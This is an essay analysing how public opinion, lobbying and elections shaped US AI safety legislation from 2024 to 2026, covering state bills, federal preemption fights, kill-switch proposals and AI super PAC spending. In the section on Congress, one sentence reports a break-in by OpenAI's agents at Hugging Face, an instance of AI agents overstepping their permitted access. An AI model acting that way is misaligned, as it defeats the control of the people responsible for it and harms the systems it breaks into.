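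This is useful evidence because the emails were assigned at random and went to real legislative offices. But a click is a small commitment, a staff member may have made it, and there is some reason to doubt that it leads to more. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments in two state legislatures, in which lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators expert advice on bills already under consideration. The advice had no detectable effect on whether legislators co-sponsored the bills or posted about them on social media. Information seems to be much more effective at getting legislators to read about an issue than at winning their support for a bill they already know about. The Schiffs' experiment also took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, when an email about AI was a novelty. Legislators' offices now presumably get several a day.

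### Do voters reward prevention?

A legislator who takes up AI safety will want to know whether voters will be grateful, and Healy and Malhotra's main result is discouraging. They examined federal disaster spending and presidential votes in American counties at the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself at other elections and allowed for national swings, so a county that always votes Republican or floods often would not distort the result.

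Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, produced no detectable gain. Presidents spent accordingly, with the federal government putting an average of $3.05 billion a year into relief and $195 million into preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

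Neglecting disaster preparedness was expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 per cent more on it over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. They counted a cycle as the three years before an election, and damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending totalled $670 million over two cycles, so the extra 1 per cent cost $6.7 million. Each extra dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in damage.

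That covers one four-year election cycle, but a levee lasts longer. To value the later savings, they assumed that future money should be discounted at 4 per cent interest a year and that defences lose 6 per cent of their effect a year. Over four years, these assumptions reduce the savings by factors of 1.17 and 1.26, so each cycle's saving is worth the previous one's divided by about 1.47. With the first cycle discounted in the same way, the savings are $5.00, $3.39, $2.30 and so on, which add up to about $15.

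The estimate is rough. The statistical margin of error alone puts the saving in one cycle anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 for each dollar spent, though even the low end exceeds the cost. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and governments tend to do the most urgent work first, so the next dollar would probably save less.

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but their tests rule out the simplest kind of myopia. Voters rewarded relief spending from earlier in a president's term about as much as relief spending in an election year. They also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is unlikely to explain why preparedness went unrewarded. Voters responded only to relief paid directly to individuals, not to relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Almost no preparedness money went to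 individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would have rewarded preparedness money paid that way.

Politicians get little reward for alignment policy, for the same reasons they get little for preparedness. If a safety rule prevents an attack by stopping a model from helping with it, the benefit is spread over everyone and nobody can identify the people it saved. After a visible harm, a politician can question executives on television, announce an investigation and get compensation for named victims. A politician who cares about re-election would put more effort into these responses than into testing requirements, even if the requirements did far more good.

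The $15 figure shouldn't be applied to AI, because no one has twenty years of records on the damage that frontier models do with and without precautions. Alignment work may also lose its value much faster than a levee, since developers replace their models within months and a safeguard for one model may not work on the next. Companies would provide most of the money, so politicians wouldn't need to raise taxes for it, but they would face organised opponents, which flood control rarely has.

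The most serious challenge to Healy and Malhotra is *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), which asked people directly. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. People brought up prevention almost as often as relief before the survey had mentioned either, so they are unlikely to have invented a view on the spot, which is a real worry with polls about AI. When asked about an imaginary governor seeking re-election, they rewarded higher spending on prevention 3.3 times as much as higher spending on relief, even though the question said that the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it.

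Both results could be right. Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had spent, which hardly any voters learn about a real official. They suggest that voters fail to reward prevention because they don't hear about it, and they cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. This explanation fits the referendum record, since voters can read on the ballot what they are deciding. Of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022, 82 per cent passed, slightly more than for such referendums in general. In elections for office, voters still seem to give little reward for prevention, much as Healy and Malhotra described. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that local prevention plans significantly reduced the damage disasters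 did to municipal budgets, but that voters gave mayors no credit for the plans.

Prevention wins more political support when people can see it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent heavily on airport security, which every passenger has to queue for. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency's Project Impact programme gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the vote for the Democrats, who then held the presidency, held up 1.9 percentage points better in those communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a public inspector who announces which models failed a test and what their developers had to fix before release.

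## Which American AI safety laws has public pressure moved?

Public pressure had its clearest success in American AI policy in July 2025, when it helped persuade the Senate not to block state AI laws. Its effect on what those laws require is much harder to find. The best-known ones, in California and New York, are weaker than their sponsors wanted, and Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models by early December 2026.

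Large majorities favoured AI rules throughout this period, so polls alone can't explain why one bill passed and another failed. Better evidence of how much the public mattered comes from who asked for each change, when they asked, and whether someone with more direct influence wanted the same thing.

### California

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely, which became known as a "kill switch". The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It would also have required a yearly outside audit and let the state's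 attorney general sue.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. AI safety groups, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, many Hollywood performers and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments and got several. Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

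Both sides had polls in their favour. In the AI Policy Institute's last survey before the final vote, about 70 per cent of Californians supported the bill and 13 per cent opposed it. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against, after telling people that the bill could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. Support varied so much with the description that few Californians can have had a settled view of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom could reasonably have concluded that voters would not punish him for either signing or vetoing it.

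The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. The objection has some merit, since a small model that helps run a hospital may endanger more people than a large one that writes advertisements. But a governor who mainly wanted wider coverage could have asked for a wider bill. Newsom had also said he worried about a chilling effect on the industry, and many of California's largest companies had raised similar concerns with him. Industry pressure is therefore at least as good an explanation for the veto as the one he gave.

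That September Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes in elections and digital copies of actors. The harms these bills addressed already had victims, who could describe what had happened to them. SB 1047 aimed to prevent harms that hadn't happened yet, and politicians get little credit for prevention, as Healy and Malhotra found with disaster preparedness.

Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The law imposes publishing and reporting duties and protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but it has no shutdown requirement and doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model.

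Public opinion had changed little in that year, but the bill and the companies' attitude to it had changed a lot. After the veto, Newsom asked for advice from a group of academics co-led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener rewrote his new bill around it. Legislators then cut the maximum fine and removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, and Anthropic endorsed the resulting bill.

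Public pressure may still explain why there was a second bill. A governor who has vetoed a popular measure has some reason to want another he can sign, and Newsom spoke of working with the legislature again when he issued the veto. But public pressure predicts only that he would sign some bill, and the experts' report and the companies' objections explain the contents of the one he signed much better.

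California went further in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills on outside checks. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes their main provisions. SB 813, which has a date of 1 January 2028, requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations", private bodies that will assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out covered audits.

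Neither law includes the kill switch that SB 1047 would have required. They revive part of its proposal for outside audits, but start by setting rules for who may conduct them. That order is sensible, because an audit by an unqualified firm that depends on the developer for its fees is of little use. It also means that Californians will wait years to learn whether the audits are any good.

Newsom's office announced the signings on 9 September, the same week that an Anthropic researcher's resignation put AI back in the headlines. The resignation can't have produced the laws, because both bills dated from early 2025 and the legislature had finished its session on 31 August. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, had been pressing for SB 813 from the start. OpenAI also said on 9 September that it supported state legislation to strengthen "the broader AI safety ecosystem",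 so Newsom no longer had to choose between voters and the whole industry, as he had in 2024.

### New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 by large majorities. That version would have required the largest developers to write and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

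After New York's legislature passes a bill, the governor can agree to sign it on condition that legislators pass negotiated changes, known as chapter amendments, when they next meet. This moves the bargaining from public votes to private talks between the governor and the bill's sponsors, where companies and their lobbyists have an advantage over voters who think the bill has already passed.

Governor Kathy Hochul asked for the changes. Technology companies and trade groups had lobbied her for months, arguing that the bill was unworkable or would drive away investment. According to press reports, her first proposal replaced nearly all the text with wording from California's SB 53. More than 150 parents wrote to her in December asking her to sign the bill unchanged. She and the sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, agreed on a version close to SB 53, which she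 signed later that month.

The main differences between the two states' bills are easiest to see side by side.

| Bill | Releasing a dangerous model | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Forbidden if the risk was unreasonable | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 53 (signed in 2025) | Not forbidden | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million |
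| RAISE Act as passed | Forbidden if the risk was unreasonable | 72 hours | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations |
| RAISE Act as signed | Not forbidden | 72 hours | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |

Hochul cut the fines by 90% and removed the only provision that could have kept a model off the market. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. California has no such office. The final law is therefore a little stricter than SB 53 but much weaker than the bill legislators passed.

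Lobbying is the obvious explanation for the cuts, but a wish for consistency may also have contributed. A company that sells the same model everywhere can fairly complain if two states require different safety plans. Copying SB 53 also made the law harder to attack as part of a confusing patchwork, at a time when President Trump was threatening to sue states over their AI laws. Both motives would have pushed Hochul in the same direction as the lobbyists, so their effects are hard to separate. The cut to the fines is more revealing, because consistency gave Hochul no strong reason to make it. A company can follow one set of duties in both states even if the fines for breaking them differ.

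The parents' letter failed in its stated aim, but it shows that some voters were watching, and it may have made an outright veto less attractive. Hochul was to face voters in November 2026, and she could see from the legislature's margins that few politicians in either party wanted to be on record against the bill.

### The 99 to 1 vote

Congress came close to blocking states from enforcing their AI laws, which would have left both state laws with little effect. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. Several members who voted for it later said they had not known about the ban.

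Supporters put the ban in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 of 100 votes. But the Senate's rules allow only provisions that affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband. A state could take the money or enforce its AI laws, but not both.

An unusually broad coalition opposed the ban. Forty state attorneys general, more than 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors wrote letters against it. Child-safety groups, unions, musicians and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon campaigned against it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against it in the *New York Times*, though other large technology companies wanted a single federal standard. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, found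 that voters opposed the ban by about three to one.

The last two days are the best evidence that this opposition mattered. On Sunday 29 June, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban with exceptions for laws on child safety and on copying people's voices or likenesses. Child-safety campaigners and conservative activists said the exceptions would not work, and by Monday evening Blackburn had abandoned the deal. Nothing else obvious had changed in that day. She also had a reason to care about the issue at home, because a recent Tennessee law protected Nashville musicians from AI copies of their voices. Early on Tuesday the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban.

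The margin overstates opposition to the ban. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the remaining supporters didn't have the votes to keep it and had little to gain from publicly backing it in a 4 a.m. vote. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Perhaps a handful of Republicans decided the outcome, and the rest followed once they knew the result.

The best alternative explanation is that state officials were defending their own powers. Governors and attorneys general don't like Congress telling them which laws they may enforce, whatever the subject, and senators listen to their state's governor. I don't think this is entirely separate from public pressure, since these officials also answer to voters and many of their letters emphasized popular protections for children. But some of the same governors might have objected to a ban on state rules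 for, say, cement, even if the public had no interest in it.

The White House continued to push for a federal standard to replace state AI laws. Trump called for one in November 2025, and Republican leaders looked for a way to attach it to the yearly defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They gave up in early December after many of the same opponents objected. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told other agencies to look for ways to withhold broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, but the prospect of a lawsuit can make states more hesitant to regulate. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a law that would override state laws.

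By the summer of 2026, the debate had shifted from whether to override state laws to what the states' residents should get in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It combined federal rules with preemption for three years instead of ten. One AI safety group still said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Other Democrats also had doubts, and a leading House Democrat undercut the draft within days, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

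It isn't clear that the public would object to preempting state laws in exchange for federal protections. Many of the voters who told the AI Policy Institute that states should act until Congress passes a federal law could presumably accept preemption if that law were strong. The ban that the coalition fought in 2025 was easier to oppose because it offered states no federal protections in return.

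### Congress in 2026

Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, created a voluntary arrangement for frontier developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments. The order explicitly rejected the stronger option of compulsory licensing before release. In August the White House shared an outline of the framework with a handful of companies but did not publish the details, which makes it hard for voters to judge the arrangement. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the details, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under freedom of information law.

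Members of Congress were meanwhile introducing many AI bills. PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) links the Democratic ones to pressure from voters worried about AI's effects on their communities. The link is plausible but doesn't show much influence, since a bill is easy to introduce and lets a politician answer worried constituents whether or not it ever gets a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills got through House committees over the summer but none had reached the floor by 17 September. Even Obernolte's modest proposal to write the existing federal AI standards office into law had got no further than approval by the House science committee in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

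The most developed House bill on frontier models was the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader package, the Great American AI Act. A developer's duties under the bill depend on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They include publishing model cards (short documents on what a model can do and how its developer tested it), assessing and managing catastrophic risks, reporting incidents and submitting to independent audits. The bill would also replace differing state standards with uniform national ones.

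On paper, the audits make it stricter than SB 53. How much it would add for Californians depends on which state rules it displaced, and a uniform standard would prevent states from adopting stricter rules later.

#### A resignation and three weeks of talks

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, warning that the race to build AI systems that improve themselves could lead to human extinction. On 10 September Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. The negotiators were Cruz, Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican majority leader John Thune. LaCasse writes that people familiar with the talks said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill, which they described as the only realistic chance of passing AI safety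 legislation before the November elections.

Thune's involvement mattered because the majority leader largely decides what the Senate votes on. Cruz's was more surprising because a little over a year earlier he had tried to block the states from acting at all. If the resignation did bring these three together, it is the best example so far of a single event moving AI safety up the federal agenda.

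There are reasons to doubt that it did so alone. The claim comes from unnamed people close to the talks, who had an interest in making the bill sound urgent. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026), published a day later, describes the disagreements as old ones returning, so the senators had probably been talking for some time. Members of Congress had also had since July to think about the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. There is no sign that voters demanded this particular bill. Coxon's warning seems to have reached senators mostly through the press, with general public alarm giving them a reason to take it seriously.

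OpenAI was lobbying for a bill in the same week. On 9 September Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, published a plan that included asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and building global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". LaCasse reports that the company also emailed congressional offices that day, urging them to act. On 12 September Amodei said the industry must slow down. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and that Elon Musk added his support.

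Public pressure may partly explain this change, but OpenAI had said in 2024 that safety rules belonged at the federal level, and a federal law was also the most likely way to get rid of differing state ones. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest more cynically that OpenAI and Anthropic may have wanted a slowdown because they were spending money so fast, and that safety was a respectable reason to give. A slowdown that bound every competitor would have cost a company less than slowing down alone. The companies could have all of these motives at once, and they haven't had to choose between them. A useful test would be whether they would still lobby for mandatory rules in a bill that left state laws in place.

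The Senate draft was potentially much stronger than any law a state had passed. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted the government to have the power to block the release of some models, with a role for the federal courts. Under one version, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). In exchange, the draft would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

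A duty of care postpones most of the argument, because someone still has to decide which steps are reasonable for a technology that changes every few months. If a court decides, it will probably hear evidence mainly from current and former industry workers. The power to block a release is more definite and would have restored what Newsom had vetoed and Hochul had removed.

By 15 September, senators in both parties were predicting that nothing would pass. Florida's Rick Scott pointed out that Congress had not finished a budget. Virginia's Mark Warner told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce a bill before the election. Attention had come so late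 in the session that senators had only weeks to agree on a text.

#### The kill switch

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a narrower bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would have required anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a shutdown mechanism controlled by the company, not the government. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy thought a wider bill "would be impossible" before the election and unlikely in the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

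On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if one senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul said an open-ended requirement could cover systems throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

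One senator, Paul, was able to stop a bill for roughly the off switch that voters had overwhelmingly endorsed in the AI Policy Institute's survey. Still, his question was fair, and if the short bill had passed without debate, officials or courts would have had to answer it. The episode doesn't show how many other senators agreed with him, because none of them had to take a position.

Two other Senate proposals got no further. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) presents this as a rare moment of cooperation. Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to ban superintelligence outright.

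None of these proposals had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Main idea | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Audits, incident reports and risk assessments, under one national standard | Introduced in July; not passed by the House |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune talks | Duty of care and power to block a release, in exchange for preemption | Stalled in late September |
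| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Shutdown mechanism under the company's control | Blocked by Paul's objection on 16 September |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Rules covering national security, civil liberties and labour | No Senate vote |
| Sanders proposal | Ban on superintelligence | No Senate vote |

Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

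### Is it easier to stop a law than to pass one?

At first sight, public pressure has been much more effective at stopping unpopular measures than at passing demanding ones. Opponents of preemption kept it out of the budget bill in July 2025 and the defence bill that December. Supporters of strict safety rules lost SB 1047 to a veto, and in New York they lost the ban on dangerous releases and most of the fines. They have not yet won a vote in Congress. They got SB 53 through only after the provisions that companies disliked most had been removed. SB 813 and AB 1405 got through later, but without the kill switch.

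But the companies have the same record. They stopped SB 1047 but failed to get a ban on state laws passed, even with the support of the president and the leaders of both chambers. Paul needed no public support to stop the kill switch bill. American legislatures make it easy for anyone to block change, which helps explain why even very popular proposals often failed in Gilens and Page's data. Much of public pressure's apparent power to block laws probably comes from the advantage that anyone defending existing law has.

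The executive order of December 2025 supports this reading. It had much the same aim as the two failed attempts in Congress and many of the same opponents, but they could not stop it because it needed only one signature. Newsom's veto and Hochul's amendments were also decisions by one person. Public pressure has worked best when it was enough to frighten a few members of a closely divided legislature, and worst when a single executive had already decided. This pattern is based on about half a dozen cases, several of which influenced one another, so it could easily be wrong.

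Public pressure explains part of the 99 to 1 vote. Republicans controlled the Senate, their president wanted the whole bill passed within days, and a deal on banning state AI laws was already in place. General inertia would not have broken that deal, but Blackburn did, after a public campaign that included her own party's activists. The issue's simplicity also helped, since voters need no technical knowledge to dislike the idea of states being unable to protect children from chatbots for ten years.

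Demanding laws lack this advantage, because much of their strictness depends on details such as fines and audits. Legislators and governors changed these details in private, much as Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict. The public seems to have had some influence over whether California and New York passed a law, but very little over how strict it was.

### What the next Congress might pass

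The November 2026 midterms gave Democrats control of Congress from January, and many of them want to legislate on AI. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the party sees AI's rapid growth as a reason to act. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), technology governance expert Nuala O'Connor sees support in both parties for safety requirements, possibly including mandatory independent testing.

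Hashim (2026) makes the boldest forecast in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the day after the election. He expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with tough safety standards, compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and narrower preemption. He thinks even strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm they had taken care to avoid, might be possible. He bases this mostly on the Senate, where Democrats looked likely to have up to 56 seats and so would need as few as four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require.

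That gets a bill to the president's desk, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. With 56 senators and 261 House members, the upper end of Hashim's likely range for the House, Democrats would need all of their own votes plus those of 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans. The June split over the Obernolte and Trahan draft suggests that they would lose some Democratic votes.

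Hashim thinks Trump might sign, because the president hates losing and may replace the advisers who led his party to defeat, and because AI companies are likely to tone down their opposition before a possible Democratic presidency in 2029. All of this could happen, but each step depends on a guess about one unpredictable man, as Hashim more or less admits. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, starts from the same election result but expects the threat of a veto to force Congress towards a lighter law. Cato would like that outcome, just as Hashim seems to want Trump to sign, but Londono's prediction requires less to change. In June Trump ruled out compulsory licensing before release, and requiring government approval for the most powerful models would be hard to distinguish from licensing.

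Democrats could offer Trump a single federal standard, which he has wanted since at least 2025 and has failed to get from a Republican Congress. A law that preempted state rules in exchange for audits and compulsory testing, without government approval of each model, would let both sides claim a success. Negotiators would have to decide how much state law to preempt and who checks the tests, and the public has so far had the least influence on questions like these.

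## Did American voters reward or punish candidates over AI in 2026?

Some voters probably held AI against candidates in November 2026, but most of them seem to have been thinking about data centres and electricity bills. There is very little evidence that anyone won or lost a seat over the safety of frontier models. Republicans lost all over the country, often in places where nobody had made AI an issue, so the effect of AI is hard to isolate.

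### The two networks

Most of the AI money came from two networks of super PACs. One of them, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025, backed by about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors.

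The network copied its methods from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model as raising a huge sum, using it to punish candidates who favour regulation, and giving money to allies in both parties. Much of the model's power comes from fear, because a legislator who has watched a colleague lose may drop a bill without anyone spending money on the next race.

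Public First started a few months later as a counterweight and wants stronger safeguards. Its main backer is Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the network's parent nonprofit, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million without that restriction. The restriction has less effect than it seems to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

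The nonprofit doesn't have to name those donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to super PACs, even though the group wants AI companies to be more open. Citation Needed's *Networks* notes that critics also suspect Anthropic of supporting rules that would help its own business.

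Each network has one arm that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans.

### How much they spent

Published totals for AI money in the midterms range from $72.3 million to more than $500 million, mostly because they count different things. The lowest comes from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, it follows selected PACs with known ties to the AI industry, and only in federal elections. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. White's total is higher even though the count stopped on 3 November, three days before Transformer's, most likely because the two trackers include different committees.

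The larger totals include money that AI super PACs did not spend on candidates. Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) counts the money 17 groups had raised by June, which was more than four times what they had spent. White, in *Tech Influence Watch*, also counts donations by AI and cryptocurrency companies and their senior staff, including ordinary gifts to parties.

| Total | Tracker | What it counts |
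|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Transformer | Spending for or against federal candidates by a list of AI-linked PACs |
| $79 million | White | The same kind of spending, with a different list of committees |
| $237 million | Tech Oversight | Money raised by 17 groups up to June 2026 |
| $250 million | White | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |
| $526.6 million | White | Political donations from both industries and their senior staff |

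Adding these figures together would count the same dollar several times: when a donor gives it, when a PAC receives it and when the PAC spends it. The two lowest totals are the most useful for judging the effect on congressional races, but they are incomplete. According to Citation Needed's *Frequently asked questions*, White's tracker leaves out state races, where the AI industry has been spending heavily.

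Of the $72.3 million, Gage attributes $44.4 million to groups that want stronger rules and $27.9 million to groups that want lighter ones, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, nearly twice as much as both sides combined.

### Alex Bores in New York

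The networks' most expensive fight was over one House seat, New York's 12th district. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and has the highest income per person of any in the country, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). It is so Democratic that the party's June 2026 primary would almost certainly decide who replaced the retiring Jerry Nadler. Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025.

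Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. It argued in an early advertisement that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks implies a figure nearer $13 million, but by either estimate, much more outside AI money was spent supporting Bores than opposing him. The two networks spent more than two-fifths of their combined primary spending on this race.

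Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future could claim that it had helped defeat the author of an AI law, which might deter state legislators from writing others. But the winner had also promised to take AI safety seriously, so the network spent $8.1 million without obviously changing how the seat's next holder would vote on AI. The result is also weak evidence of what voters wanted, because those who cared about AI safety could have chosen either man, and those who disliked technology money in politics could see plenty of it on both sides.

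Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, did better, winning the state's 11th district House seat with Public First's support. Sponsoring a well-known AI safety bill evidently doesn't end a career in Democratic politics, but two candidates are too few to show whether it helps.

After New York, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. Such spending can win a future legislator's goodwill and produce an impressive win record, but that record can mislead because safe seats don't test what voters think. Fairshake, for example, backed winners in 86 of 93 races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

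### "Data Center Darline"

Leading the Future's affiliates spent more backing the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina than they did on any other competitive general election race. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports nearly $4.1 million, including Graham's primary runoff, and Gage found $3.2 million in federal records.

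The Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". Her advertisements presented Graham as a puppet of President Trump who cared more about promoting his data centre than about the cost of living. Graham lost, in what Newsweek called one of the most shocking Senate results of the night.

Andrews combined attacks over data centres, prices and loyalty to an unpopular president, so the result can't show whether AI money itself had become a liability. In Kansas, AI groups spent only $81,000 in support of the Republican senator Roger Marshall, and he lost too. Republican senators in conservative states could therefore lose even without millions of dollars in AI money behind them.

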